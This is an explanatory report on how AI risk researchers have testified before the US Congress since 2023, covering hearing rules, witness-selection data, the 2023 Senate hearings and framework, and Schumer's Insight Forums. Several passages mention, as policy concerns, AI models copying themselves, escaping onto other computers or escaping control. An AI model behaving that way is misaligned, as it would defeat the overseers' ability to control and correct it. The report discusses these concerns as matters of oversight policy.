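# AI risk researchers as witnesses before the US Congress, 2023–2026

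## How Congress chooses witnesses and what an invitation can show

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, which gather evidence by inviting outsiders to speak. Since 2023 these outsiders have included AI risk researchers, whose main public work is on catastrophic harm from advanced AI or the loss of human control over it. They have testified at public hearings, joined closed meetings of senators and briefed members in private. The earliest of these events was the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. The latest followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

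It is easy to establish that AI risk researchers testified before Congress, but much harder to establish whether their testimony changed anything Congress did. An invitation is mainly evidence about whoever sent it, so it helps to know who chooses the witnesses and what kinds of people Congress usually invites.

### How a hearing works

A hearing is a formal session of a committee or subcommittee, normally public and on the record. Senate Rule XXVI authorises every standing committee to hold hearings and to subpoena witnesses, and House committees have similar powers. Individual members do not have these powers. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the subject, calls the hearing and makes the final decision on most of the witnesses. A witness needs an invitation to testify, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's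 nonpartisan research office.

Committee staff first draw up names and often interview the candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to get a range of views, but a committee may invite only people who hold a particular view. A Congressional Research Service checklist for Senate staff (2026) recommends choosing witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders", which presumably could let advocacy groups suggest their own people.

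The chair then sends a letter with the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time. Some committees also explain to their other members why each witness was invited. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) entitle every member, at least three days ahead, to a memorandum with each witness's background and the reasons for the appearance. Such a memo is about the most direct evidence of why a committee wanted someone, though it includes only the reasons staff were willing to write down.

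Senate witnesses generally file written testimony at least a day before they speak, and many committees ask for it one to three days ahead. Committees seldom cap its length, so a witness can use it to set out a full argument with proposals. House committees also want a curriculum vitae and disclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists these disclosures as related federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, related payments from foreign governments, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The list does not include grants from private foundations, which many AI risk organisations use to pay their staff.

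Each witness summarises their written testimony aloud, usually in about five minutes. Most AI hearings seat the witnesses together as a panel, and members ask questions only after all the witnesses have given their statements. The chair decides the speaking order. Staff can place one witness after another so that the later speaker answers the earlier one, and they can place a celebrity where camera coverage will be most useful.

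Questions take up most of the time. In the House each member gets five minutes. The Senate has no such rule for the whole chamber, but several of its committees have adopted one. Members of the two parties usually alternate by seniority, though some chairs go by order of arrival. The arithmetic matters for any witness with an unfamiliar case to make. Four opening statements take twenty minutes, while a single round of questions from twenty members takes a hundred. So how much a witness gets to say depends mainly on whether members choose to ask that witness anything, and staff have often drafted the questions beforehand. (This is why a witness's share of the words spoken is worth measuring.)

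According to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide to Senate testimony (2026), Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public session within 21 business days. Committees usually also publish a printed hearing, which can include witnesses' written statements, their written answers to senators' later questions, and letters from people who did not testify. Someone the chair did not invite can therefore still get an argument into the record if the committee accepts it, although few members are likely to read it there.

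### Witnesses the minority chooses

The minority party usually gets its own witnesses by custom, and it can invoke a formal right to them if custom fails. Under clause 2(j)(1) of House Rule XI, if a majority of the minority members ask the chair before a hearing ends, the minority may call witnesses of its choice on at least one day of that hearing. Paragraph 4(d) of Senate Rule XXVI is nearly identical but exempts the Appropriations Committee. Both rules go back to the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. A joint committee of the two chambers had proposed the idea a few years earlier as a safeguard for the infrequent hearings at which the majority left the minority out altogether.

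Members hardly ever invoke the minority's formal right to call witnesses. Majority and minority staff usually negotiate, and the chair invites the people the minority wants, since the minority could otherwise use that right. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) says this happens in the vast majority of Senate hearings. Its *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the House, with a few exceptions, including a House Financial Services hearing in April 2017 that reconvened two days later to hear the minority's witnesses.

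Even when the minority uses its right to call witnesses, the chair keeps much of the control. The chair picks the date and place, decides whether the minority's witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and can hold them to the announced subject. Each House committee is also the sole judge of whether testimony is pertinent. Under some House committees' rules, the minority may treat its right as satisfied once it has had a single witness, and House panels with one minority witness and three majority witnesses are common. Practice in the Senate varies more. The Finance Committee, for instance, lets every member choose witnesses and tells its staff to aim for a balance of views early in the hearings.

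An invitation from the majority matters more than one from the minority, even if both witnesses testify at the same hearing for the same amount of time. The majority can schedule a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, while the minority can only ask for one. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023 and the Senate since January 2025. A Democratic senator who chaired a subcommittee in 2024 and invited an AI risk researcher could, in principle, follow the hearing with a vote. The same senator could not do so in 2025, but a count of appearances would treat the two invitations as equal.

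### Forums and briefings

In 2023 the Senate's majority leader, the Democrat Chuck Schumer, decided that hearings were the wrong format for AI. With another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he set up nine AI Insight Forums, which ran from September to December of that year. According to VentureBeat, his reasoning was that hearings revolve around senators' questions, and he wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators and their staffs "just listen". In principle, giving experts most of the time suits a researcher with a long argument much better than a five-minute statement followed by whatever senators ask.

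Schumer's AI Insight Forums left less of a public record than committee hearings do. The law firm Mintz (2023) described them as closed-door meetings open to the whole Senate. Before the first forum, held on 13 September 2023, VentureBeat reported that press and public could not attend and that the organisers promised a readout afterwards. Schumer published his opening remarks. Because the forums were not committee sessions, the duty to post a transcript and the minority's right to call witnesses did not apply, although Schumer did share the hosting with two Republicans. He told colleagues that the forums would build on the committees' work by "supercharging" the Senate's usual process, according to Fortune (2023), which also reported a backlash over the guest list and the closed doors. Outsiders had to piece together who had attended. Tech Policy Press collected names and statements in its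 *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* and asked participants to send in whatever they had.

A member briefing is even easier to arrange. Any senator or representative can book a room, invite speakers and ask colleagues to come without a committee's agreement, so the format suits members of the minority. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, used it twice in 2026. In April he brought together two North American and two Chinese academics for a discussion of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol. *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes him as saying there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. He called a second session, bipartisan and private, for 16 September. Curi (2026) first reported it in *Scoop*, and Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private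 Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named three of the speakers: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Tegmark spoke in April and was due to speak again in September. Anyone can watch his April remarks. What he said behind closed doors will become public only if someone who was there reports it, because no one has to keep a transcript of a private briefing. The member who calls a briefing decides whether the public can see it. As a result, there is much more evidence about AI risk researchers in hearings than in private sessions, where an undecided member might feel freer to ask a naive question.

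### Whom committees have invited since 1960

*How Are Politicians Informed* provides a good baseline for judging whether an invitation to testify is unusual. Ban, Park and You gathered records of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, with the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses. They sorted the witnesses by employer or organisation into 18 types, matching the affiliations against a list of more than a million organisations that they compiled from lobbying records, campaign donations and other sources.

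Federal officials are the largest group, at 25% of witnesses. State and local governments supply 10.6%, corporations 8.9%, and think tanks and universities together 8.5%. Most AI risk researchers outside the companies would fall into this last group, whose share has grown gradually over the decades. The total number of witnesses peaked in the 1970s and had fallen to about a fifth of that level by the end of the period, though the counts for the final two years are incomplete.

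Ban and colleagues then used House hearings on legislation to study when committees call each type of witness. They first compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings held without one. When there is no bill, committees invite relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. Once there is a bill, they call more witnesses of more kinds, and the share from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups rises. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a change of purpose, from learning about the subject to finding out who will support the bill and building the case for it.

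The interpretation assumes that researchers and officials offer more analysis than other witnesses. To check this, Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analytical reasoning in House transcripts from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. Officials and researchers used such words most often, and ordinary citizens and religious groups least often. The difference is real but small, about 32 words between officials and citizens in an average testimony of 1,923. A keyword count also cannot distinguish good analysis from bad analysis that uses the same vocabulary, so the motive behind the invitations is less well established than the pattern.

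A second comparison is relevant to what happened to AI witnesses after 2024. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of witnesses who are federal officials is 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities is about two points higher, against an average of 9.3%. The drop in officials appears on the subjects the president cares most about and nearly disappears on others. The obvious explanation is that a majority does not want to give the other party's administration a platform, so it finds its experts elsewhere.

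In 2023 and 2024 a Republican House faced a Democratic president, the condition that favours outside researchers. From January 2025 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency. Based on the historical pattern, House committees should then have invited somewhat fewer think-tank and university witnesses on all subjects, including AI, even if members' views of AI risk had not changed. That effect is small, at two points, so if risk researchers largely disappeared from hearings after 2024, or became more common, something besides the ordinary effect of party control was involved.

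The third comparison concerns Congress's ability to find experts. Until 1995 an in-house body called the Office of Technology Assessment advised committees on science and new technology. That year the new Republican majority in the House abolished it and cut committee staff. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the rest. The share of research witnesses at the two committees' hearings fell by at least 24%, presumably because nobody was left who knew whom to call. Two committees are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that overworked staff welcome a ready list of articulate experts, and that some invitations may show little more than that an organisation supplied one.

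This dataset cannot be used to count AI risk researchers because it ends in 2018 and classifies people by where they work. Two professors who disagree completely about whether AI could kill everyone would fall into the same category. Ban and colleagues themselves say that views differ so much within each type that affiliation does not indicate ideology.

### Access, influence and three reasons to invite someone

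Access is the chance to put a case to members of Congress directly, and it leaves records such as witness lists and calendars. Influence is a change in what Congress does that would not have happened without that case. It can't be observed directly, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without hearing from the witness.

A witness list cannot show whether a researcher influenced a bill, because the chair's existing plans may explain both the invitation and the bill. Suppose a researcher tells a subcommittee in May that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, and in September the chair introduces a bill that creates a licensing office. The testimony may have influenced the bill, or the chair's staff may have had it in draft since March and invited the researcher because of it. Telling these apart would require dated drafts, accounts from staff, or some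 detail in the bill that appears in the testimony and nowhere earlier. Hearings do influence some bills, and Ban and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which information aired at hearings changed the content of bills.

Why, then, would a member of Congress invite an AI risk researcher? There are three plausible reasons, and they should leave different traces.

| Where to look | The member wants information | The member wants support for a position already held | The member wants to look balanced |
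|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invitation | No bill and no declared position | A bill or public position that matches the witness's | A settled position that the witness disputes |
| The panel | Witnesses who disagree about the open question | Mostly witnesses who agree with the inviter | One dissenter among several who agree with the inviter |
| The inviter's questions | Open, with follow-ups on detail | Leading, with a request to confirm | Few, or polite and general |
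| Afterwards | Staff come back for help, and the position moves | The inviter cites the testimony in favour of the existing bill | No change in anything the inviter does |

The right-hand column describes a token appearance, an invitation that shows balance or concern but does not change what the inviters do. Critics of AI companies and critics of AI risk researchers have both freely described appearances this way, usually those of each other's witnesses.

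None of these signs is strong alone. Leading questions are a poor guide because staff write many of them in advance, and even a curious member may read them out. Most hearings produce no law, so Congress's failure to act on a risk researcher's proposal is also weak evidence unless it took up an industry witness's proposals from the same hearing. Timing is better evidence, since a member who had already sponsored a bill similar to the researcher's proposals probably did not invite the researcher to help form an opinion.

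The motives for an invitation can also be mixed. A senator may want a famous ally for the cameras, while the staffer who made the call wants to know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A witness whom a senator invited purely for support can still have influence by persuading someone else on the committee. Most of this evidence is missing for closed forums and private briefings, because without a transcript there are no questions to examine, only the timing and what happened afterward.

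### Who counts as an AI risk researcher

This report counts seats. A seat is one person's appearance at one event, so someone who appears twice takes two. Deciding whom to count is more contentious because some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who build it, so the report uses two counts. The strict count covers AI risk researchers who don't work for an AI developer. The broad count adds developers' executives and safety staff who publicly argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Both counts use the person's position on the day of the appearance, so former employees, like some of the witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024, can qualify for the strict count.

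Dario Amodei, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, is excluded from the strict count because he is chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The broad count includes him because he has repeatedly warned of catastrophe. In 2023, as Broadband Breakfast mentions, he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman is included on the same grounds. Some readers will object that a company chief who calls for regulation while racing to build the technology is lobbying, and they may be right. The broad count does not account for sincerity, so it should always be presented with the strict one.

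Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman in May 2023. He is in neither count because his main public work is about what current AI gets wrong, such as its false statements and unreliable reasoning, rather than about catastrophe or loss of control. He is left out even though he works for no developer, wants tougher regulation than many people who are counted, and signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Without him, the strict count for the best-known AI hearing of 2023 is zero.

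Helen Toner is a more borderline case. Her employment raises no problem, because the seat she held on OpenAI's board until November 2023 was not a job at the company, and by the time she testified in September 2024 she was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her subject might be a problem, because much of her research has been about China and national security. The strict count includes her because, since leaving the board, she has argued mainly about whether companies can be trusted to build extremely capable AI without outside checks. Someone who gave more weight to her earlier work could reasonably exclude her.

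Aleksander Mądry is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When he attended the Insight Forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023, he was working at OpenAI, where he led the team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. He is in the broad count but not the strict one. His professorship could easily mislead anyone who works from a printed guest list, because Ban and colleagues' classification uses MIT as its example for the category of think tanks and universities.

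## The first hearings on AI risk in 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. None of the witnesses at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, were in the strict count, but two of the three at the next hearing, ten weeks later, were. Both hearings had the same chair, senior Republican and general subject, so comparing them is a reasonable way to look for any difference the risk researchers made.

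### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery, 16 May

Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice, which software had made from his speeches. ChatGPT had written the words. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then said, before any witness spoke, that Congress should require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and should make them liable for harm.

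Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee, and each had seven minutes for questions. Blumenthal told Altman he had invited him for being constructive in pointing out AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Altman had met privately with Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, before testifying.

Altman asked Congress to regulate his own industry, mainly by licensing and testing AI models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would decide which models to cover. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of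 computing that goes into a model, but he preferred to judge by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the scheme for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and that current models didn't need it.

Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. He also asked for public money for AI safety research, early access for independent scientists, and possibly an international safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead asked for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and said Congress should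 not regulate the technology itself.

Most senators asked about harm that AI was already doing or might do soon. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay Garth Brooks when software imitated his songs. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT to write a message about long lines at a polling place, and the message it wrote directed voters to a made-up address. Alex Padilla of California asked about languages other than English. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could steer voters using models that predict public opinion.

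Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman answered that he feared his industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways, but he gave no example. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that nobody had said much about long-term risk, and Blumenthal agreed that danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated.

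Several senators liked the idea of licensing AI companies. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a regulator's permission. He got Altman and Marcus to agree to an agency that could take a company's licence away. When Montgomery said existing regulators could do the work, Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Peter Welch of Vermont, who had already introduced a House bill to create an agency the year before, said Congress absolutely had to have one.

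Blumenthal warned that the companies' scientists would outmatch any agency that lacked money and expertise. Hawley said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus thought lawsuits would take too long, and Hawley questioned whether they would be slower than Congress.

The best-known demand of AI risk researchers that spring found little support at the hearing. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Hawley asked each witness about it. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but he thought safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause.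 Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus, the only signatory on the panel, did not defend the letter's main demand. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about delaying releases to 100 million people than about stopping research. Blumenthal said the rest of the world wouldn't wait, and Booker said nobody was pausing.

Blumenthal submitted a memorandum from the institute for the record. It takes up about three pages of the printed hearing and appears a few pages after a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

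Of the three motives for inviting witnesses, seeking information fits the May hearing best. Senators asked open questions, and Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. Blumenthal had already settled on transparency and liability, but he had no declared position on licences, and the witnesses disagreed about them. No witness worked mainly on the risk that Altman had once called the greatest threat to humanity. Altman had to represent that concern himself, and he had obvious reasons not to dwell on it.

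### The House Science Committee, 22 June

Five weeks later the House Science Committee held a different kind of hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest*. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired it, began with China, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. He cited a ranking in which nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese, and he called for safeguards "without overregulation". Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, gave one sentence to the view that AI posed existential risks. She spent more time on intellectual property and on the shortage of computing power for researchers outside the big companies.

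The committee heard five witnesses. Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital, asked for more competition and for public computing resources that start-ups and academics could use. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Lucas mentioned when he introduced them that Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so both had a stake in the company. The other witnesses were Rumman Chowdhury, who works on auditing algorithms, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

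Matheny's proposals were closest to those of the risk researchers. He suggested building controls into AI chips to prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He also wanted risk assessments before developers trained very large models, and reports from companies on training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more computing than any known model had then used. He justified these measures by appealing to concerns the committee already had. He said a serious accident could make the United States lose its lead, while a reputation for safety could help American AI companies as it had once helped the American aviation and drug industries.

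Neither count includes Matheny, because he ran a general policy institute, though his testimony alone might well justify including him. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report training runs above the same number of operations as Matheny's reporting threshold. This isn't evidence that the hearing changed any member's mind, because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. Matheny had also worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so he had little need of a House hearing to reach the people there.

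### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, 25 July

Blumenthal presided over another hearing in July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI, and Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook. The panel adds two seats to the strict count and three to the broad count.

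Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He told senators that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. He asked for tighter security along the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the files that contain a trained model. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, and he asked for more federal funding for the science of testing, which he thought was still at an early stage.

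Bengio expected human-level AI much sooner than he once had. He asked for licences for developers, independent audits and much more safety research. Because he thought no regulation would work perfectly, he also asked governments to fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that had escaped control, a request nobody had made in May. He suggested doing this research in secure laboratories under international oversight, partly to avoid an arms race.

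Russell's written statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), begins with the control problem he had worked on for a decade, which is how people can keep power forever over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are. He asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a compulsory off-switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Companies would have to withdraw any system that broke the rules, even if they said the problem was too hard to fix.

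The senators kept pursuing their existing interests. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists his subjects as Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of AI-related jobs. Of these, only supply chains overlapped much with what a witness had asked for. Blumenthal asked about threats to elections, as he and others had in May.

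Even so, catastrophe took up far more of the discussion than it had in May. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to collect a handful of quotations about extinction risk but grew much longer. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the discussion of existential risk as substantive in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Both were sympathetic observers who wanted the subject on the agenda, but Marcus's complaint in May that hardly anyone had mentioned it supports their accounts.

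Blumenthal's position on an agency had also shifted. In May he had mostly warned about how agencies fail. According to Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II*, he said in July that he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency that did more than react. He also wanted it to fund research on countermeasures, which was close to Bengio's proposal. The witnesses had filed written testimony beforehand, so Blumenthal could have taken the idea from Bengio before the hearing. This is the most likely case in either hearing of a senator adopting a risk researcher's idea.

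He again rejected experts' calls for a pause, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). He compared AI to the Gold Rush, with everybody racing for the gold and few law enforcers around. Leach notes that two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had publicly supported a pause by signing the letter. The same day, the Future of Life Institute published a statement by Aguirre (2023), *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, which asked Congress for the legal means to impose an immediate pause.

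In his answer, Blumenthal predicted that developers would keep going, but he didn't discuss whether they should. A senator who thinks a pause is desirable but unlikely might try to make it more likely, since Congress is one of the few bodies that could.

### The September framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page bipartisan framework for a US AI Act. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test models before release and report serious incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post, would not cover AI.

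The table compares the framework with what people had asked for at the two hearings.

| Proposal | Who raised it | September framework |
|---|---|---|
| Licences from an independent body | Altman, Marcus and Graham in May, Bengio in July | Included |
| A right to sue, with no Section 230 protection | Hawley in May, with Blumenthal's support | Included |
| Disclosure and access for outside researchers | Blumenthal's opening in May, Marcus | Included |
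| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Montgomery and Altman in May, Russell in July | Included |
| Keeping chips and models from hostile countries | Amodei, as part of supply-chain security | Included, as export controls |
| Research on countermeasures | Bengio, then Blumenthal | Left out |
| A compulsory off-switch | Russell | Left out |
| An international AI body | Marcus and Altman | Left out |
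| A pause in training | Future of Life Institute, in writing | Left out |

The senators took little from Bengio and Russell, the two witnesses who count as risk researchers under the strict definition, that they had not already heard elsewhere. Bengio asked for licences, but Altman, Marcus and Graham had all backed them ten weeks earlier. Montgomery had proposed telling people when they are dealing with a machine before Russell did. Only risk researchers had asked for a research programme on countermeasures and an off-switch, and the framework contains neither, although Blumenthal had spoken in favour of the research programme.

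Much of the rest of the framework came from the senators. Blumenthal had listed disclosure, researcher access and liability before anyone testified in May. The conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff address the worry about industry capture that Hawley and Marcus had both raised. Licensing is the provision most likely to have come from a witness, since Blumenthal hadn't mentioned it in his opening list. But given Welch's bill and Graham's enthusiasm, even licensing might have been included without the witnesses. Bengio, Russell and Amodei could still have had an influence by persuading Blumenthal that an agency was urgent. His change of tone between May and July is consistent with that, but ten weeks of private meetings and growing public alarm could explain it equally well.

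Support in principle was broad that summer. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI at the July hearing. But the framework was an outline without legal text, so a committee had nothing to amend or vote on.

Blumenthal and Hawley held their next hearing on 12 September, four days after publishing their proposals. According to Leach's list, the witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. No AI risk researcher testified. The panel matches, on a small scale, the shift that Ban and colleagues found in House witness lists once there is a bill. The senators now needed to know whether the companies would accept their proposals.

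The licensing regime never became law. The exception to Section 230 got further than the other proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill for it in June 2023, a month after Hawley told the May witnesses that one would be easy to write. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected, which was enough to block it. Blumenthal lost the chair when that Congress ended in January 2025. Altman also stopped supporting licences, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be a mistake.

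### How much of the testimony came from industry

Leach argues instead that the hearings led to so little because the technology industry shaped how senators understood AI, and so which laws seemed possible. The study covers all six of the subcommittee's hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people.

Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and interest group, then did a thematic analysis. This meant labeling passages of text, mostly about three lines long, and grouping them into recurring ideas. Leach looked in particular for ideas that relied on an existing faith in technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest, and found three that industry witnesses used and senators repeated.

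One belief Leach describes is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman mentioned curing cancer and tackling climate change while admitting that current systems could do neither, and Leach argues that senators later repeated such claims without the caveat. Another is that AI is inevitable, so trying to slow it is futile. Leach cites Blumenthal's comments on the pause and Booker's remark that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. The third is what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are defending American values against China and that strict rules would help China.

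Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the paper's method section and appendix both give 21 witnesses. The number of industry representatives also depends on which of the appendix's labels count as industry. Leach codes Marcus and Bengio as both academia and tech industry, presumably because each had helped to found AI companies, and gives some of the September 2024 witnesses mixed or former-industry labels.

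| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft | 5 | 24% |
| Everyone Leach labels simply as tech industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face when she testified | 9 | 43% |
| Also Marcus and Bengio | 11 | 52% |
| Also former staff of AI companies (Helen Toner and William Saunders) | 13 | 62% |

Counting witnesses by their job on the day, as the strict and broad counts do, nine of 21 came from industry, making it the largest single group but not a majority. The widest coding gives 62%, almost the same as ten of 16, but only by counting people who came to criticise their former employers as industry representatives. Leach's figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The appendix gives ten of 17 if the last hearing is left out and Marcus and Bengio are counted as industry.

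The average also combines hearings with different kinds of witnesses. The fourth was about journalism, and its witnesses were a professor, a magazine publisher and the heads of two media trade associations, whose members mostly wanted AI companies to pay them. In the three 2023 hearings held around the time of the framework, five of the nine witnesses worked for technology companies, or seven if Marcus and Bengio are counted with them. Leach's claim that industry dominated is therefore better supported for the period when the senators were drawing up their proposals than for the whole series.

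A headcount also misses what industry witnesses asked for. Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. Yet in May Altman had agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Blumenthal's framework centred on a licensing body. A licence that a regulator can refuse limits companies, even if Altman did not mean what he said or expected licences to burden smaller rivals more, a danger Marcus raised at the hearing. The paper leaves this out, and including it would complicate its account of the hearings.

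The order of events also casts doubt on the idea that senators picked up these themes from industry. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the chair of the full committee, listed AI's possible benefits in his opening remarks in May, before any witness had spoken, and Leach quotes this as an example of senators absorbing the industry's view. Senators could have heard that view earlier, from lobbyists or in private meetings like Altman's, but the hearings alone don't show whether they did. Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often each side used a theme or identifying who used it first.

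Senators Cory Booker and Richard Blumenthal said that a pause in AI development would not happen. The companies were less certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that he expected developers would sometimes need to stop, though he saw no reason to yet.

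## The guest lists of the nine Senate AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer held the first of his nine AI Insight Forums on 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley questioned witnesses from Nvidia and Microsoft. Altman returned to the Senate as one of its 22 guests. Outside guests had filled 165 seats across the series by early December, and AI risk researchers held four of them by the strict count. The forums have no transcripts, so the guest lists are the best record of whose advice the Senate's leaders wanted.

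### Why Schumer added forums to the hearings

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that Congress had a long history of legislation to draw on for health care or defence but almost none for AI, and that even experts weren't sure which questions lawmakers should ask (CSIS, 2023). He thought hearings would be too slow to keep up with the technology, and wanted the forums to do "years of work in a matter of months".

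The committees would still write the bills. Schumer said they had to remain the main drivers of AI policy, and he had asked each chair to look for common ground with the committee's senior member from the other party. A forum could change senators' views but couldn't amend or vote on legislation, so a guest with a proposal still needed a committee to take it up.

In October, around the time they announced the second forum, Schumer and his co-hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, introduced a bill. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have set up a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws in software, and ordered reports on data sharing, AI regulation in finance and military uses of AI. Only one forum, on general questions, had met by then, so the guests probably had little influence on the bill.

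Schumer listed "guarding against doom-day scenarios" among the subjects in his June speech, five weeks before Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, so their hearing can't be the reason the subject got a forum. The reason could have been the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March, Altman's testimony in May, or any of the hundred or more developers, researchers and advocates whom Schumer said he had already consulted.

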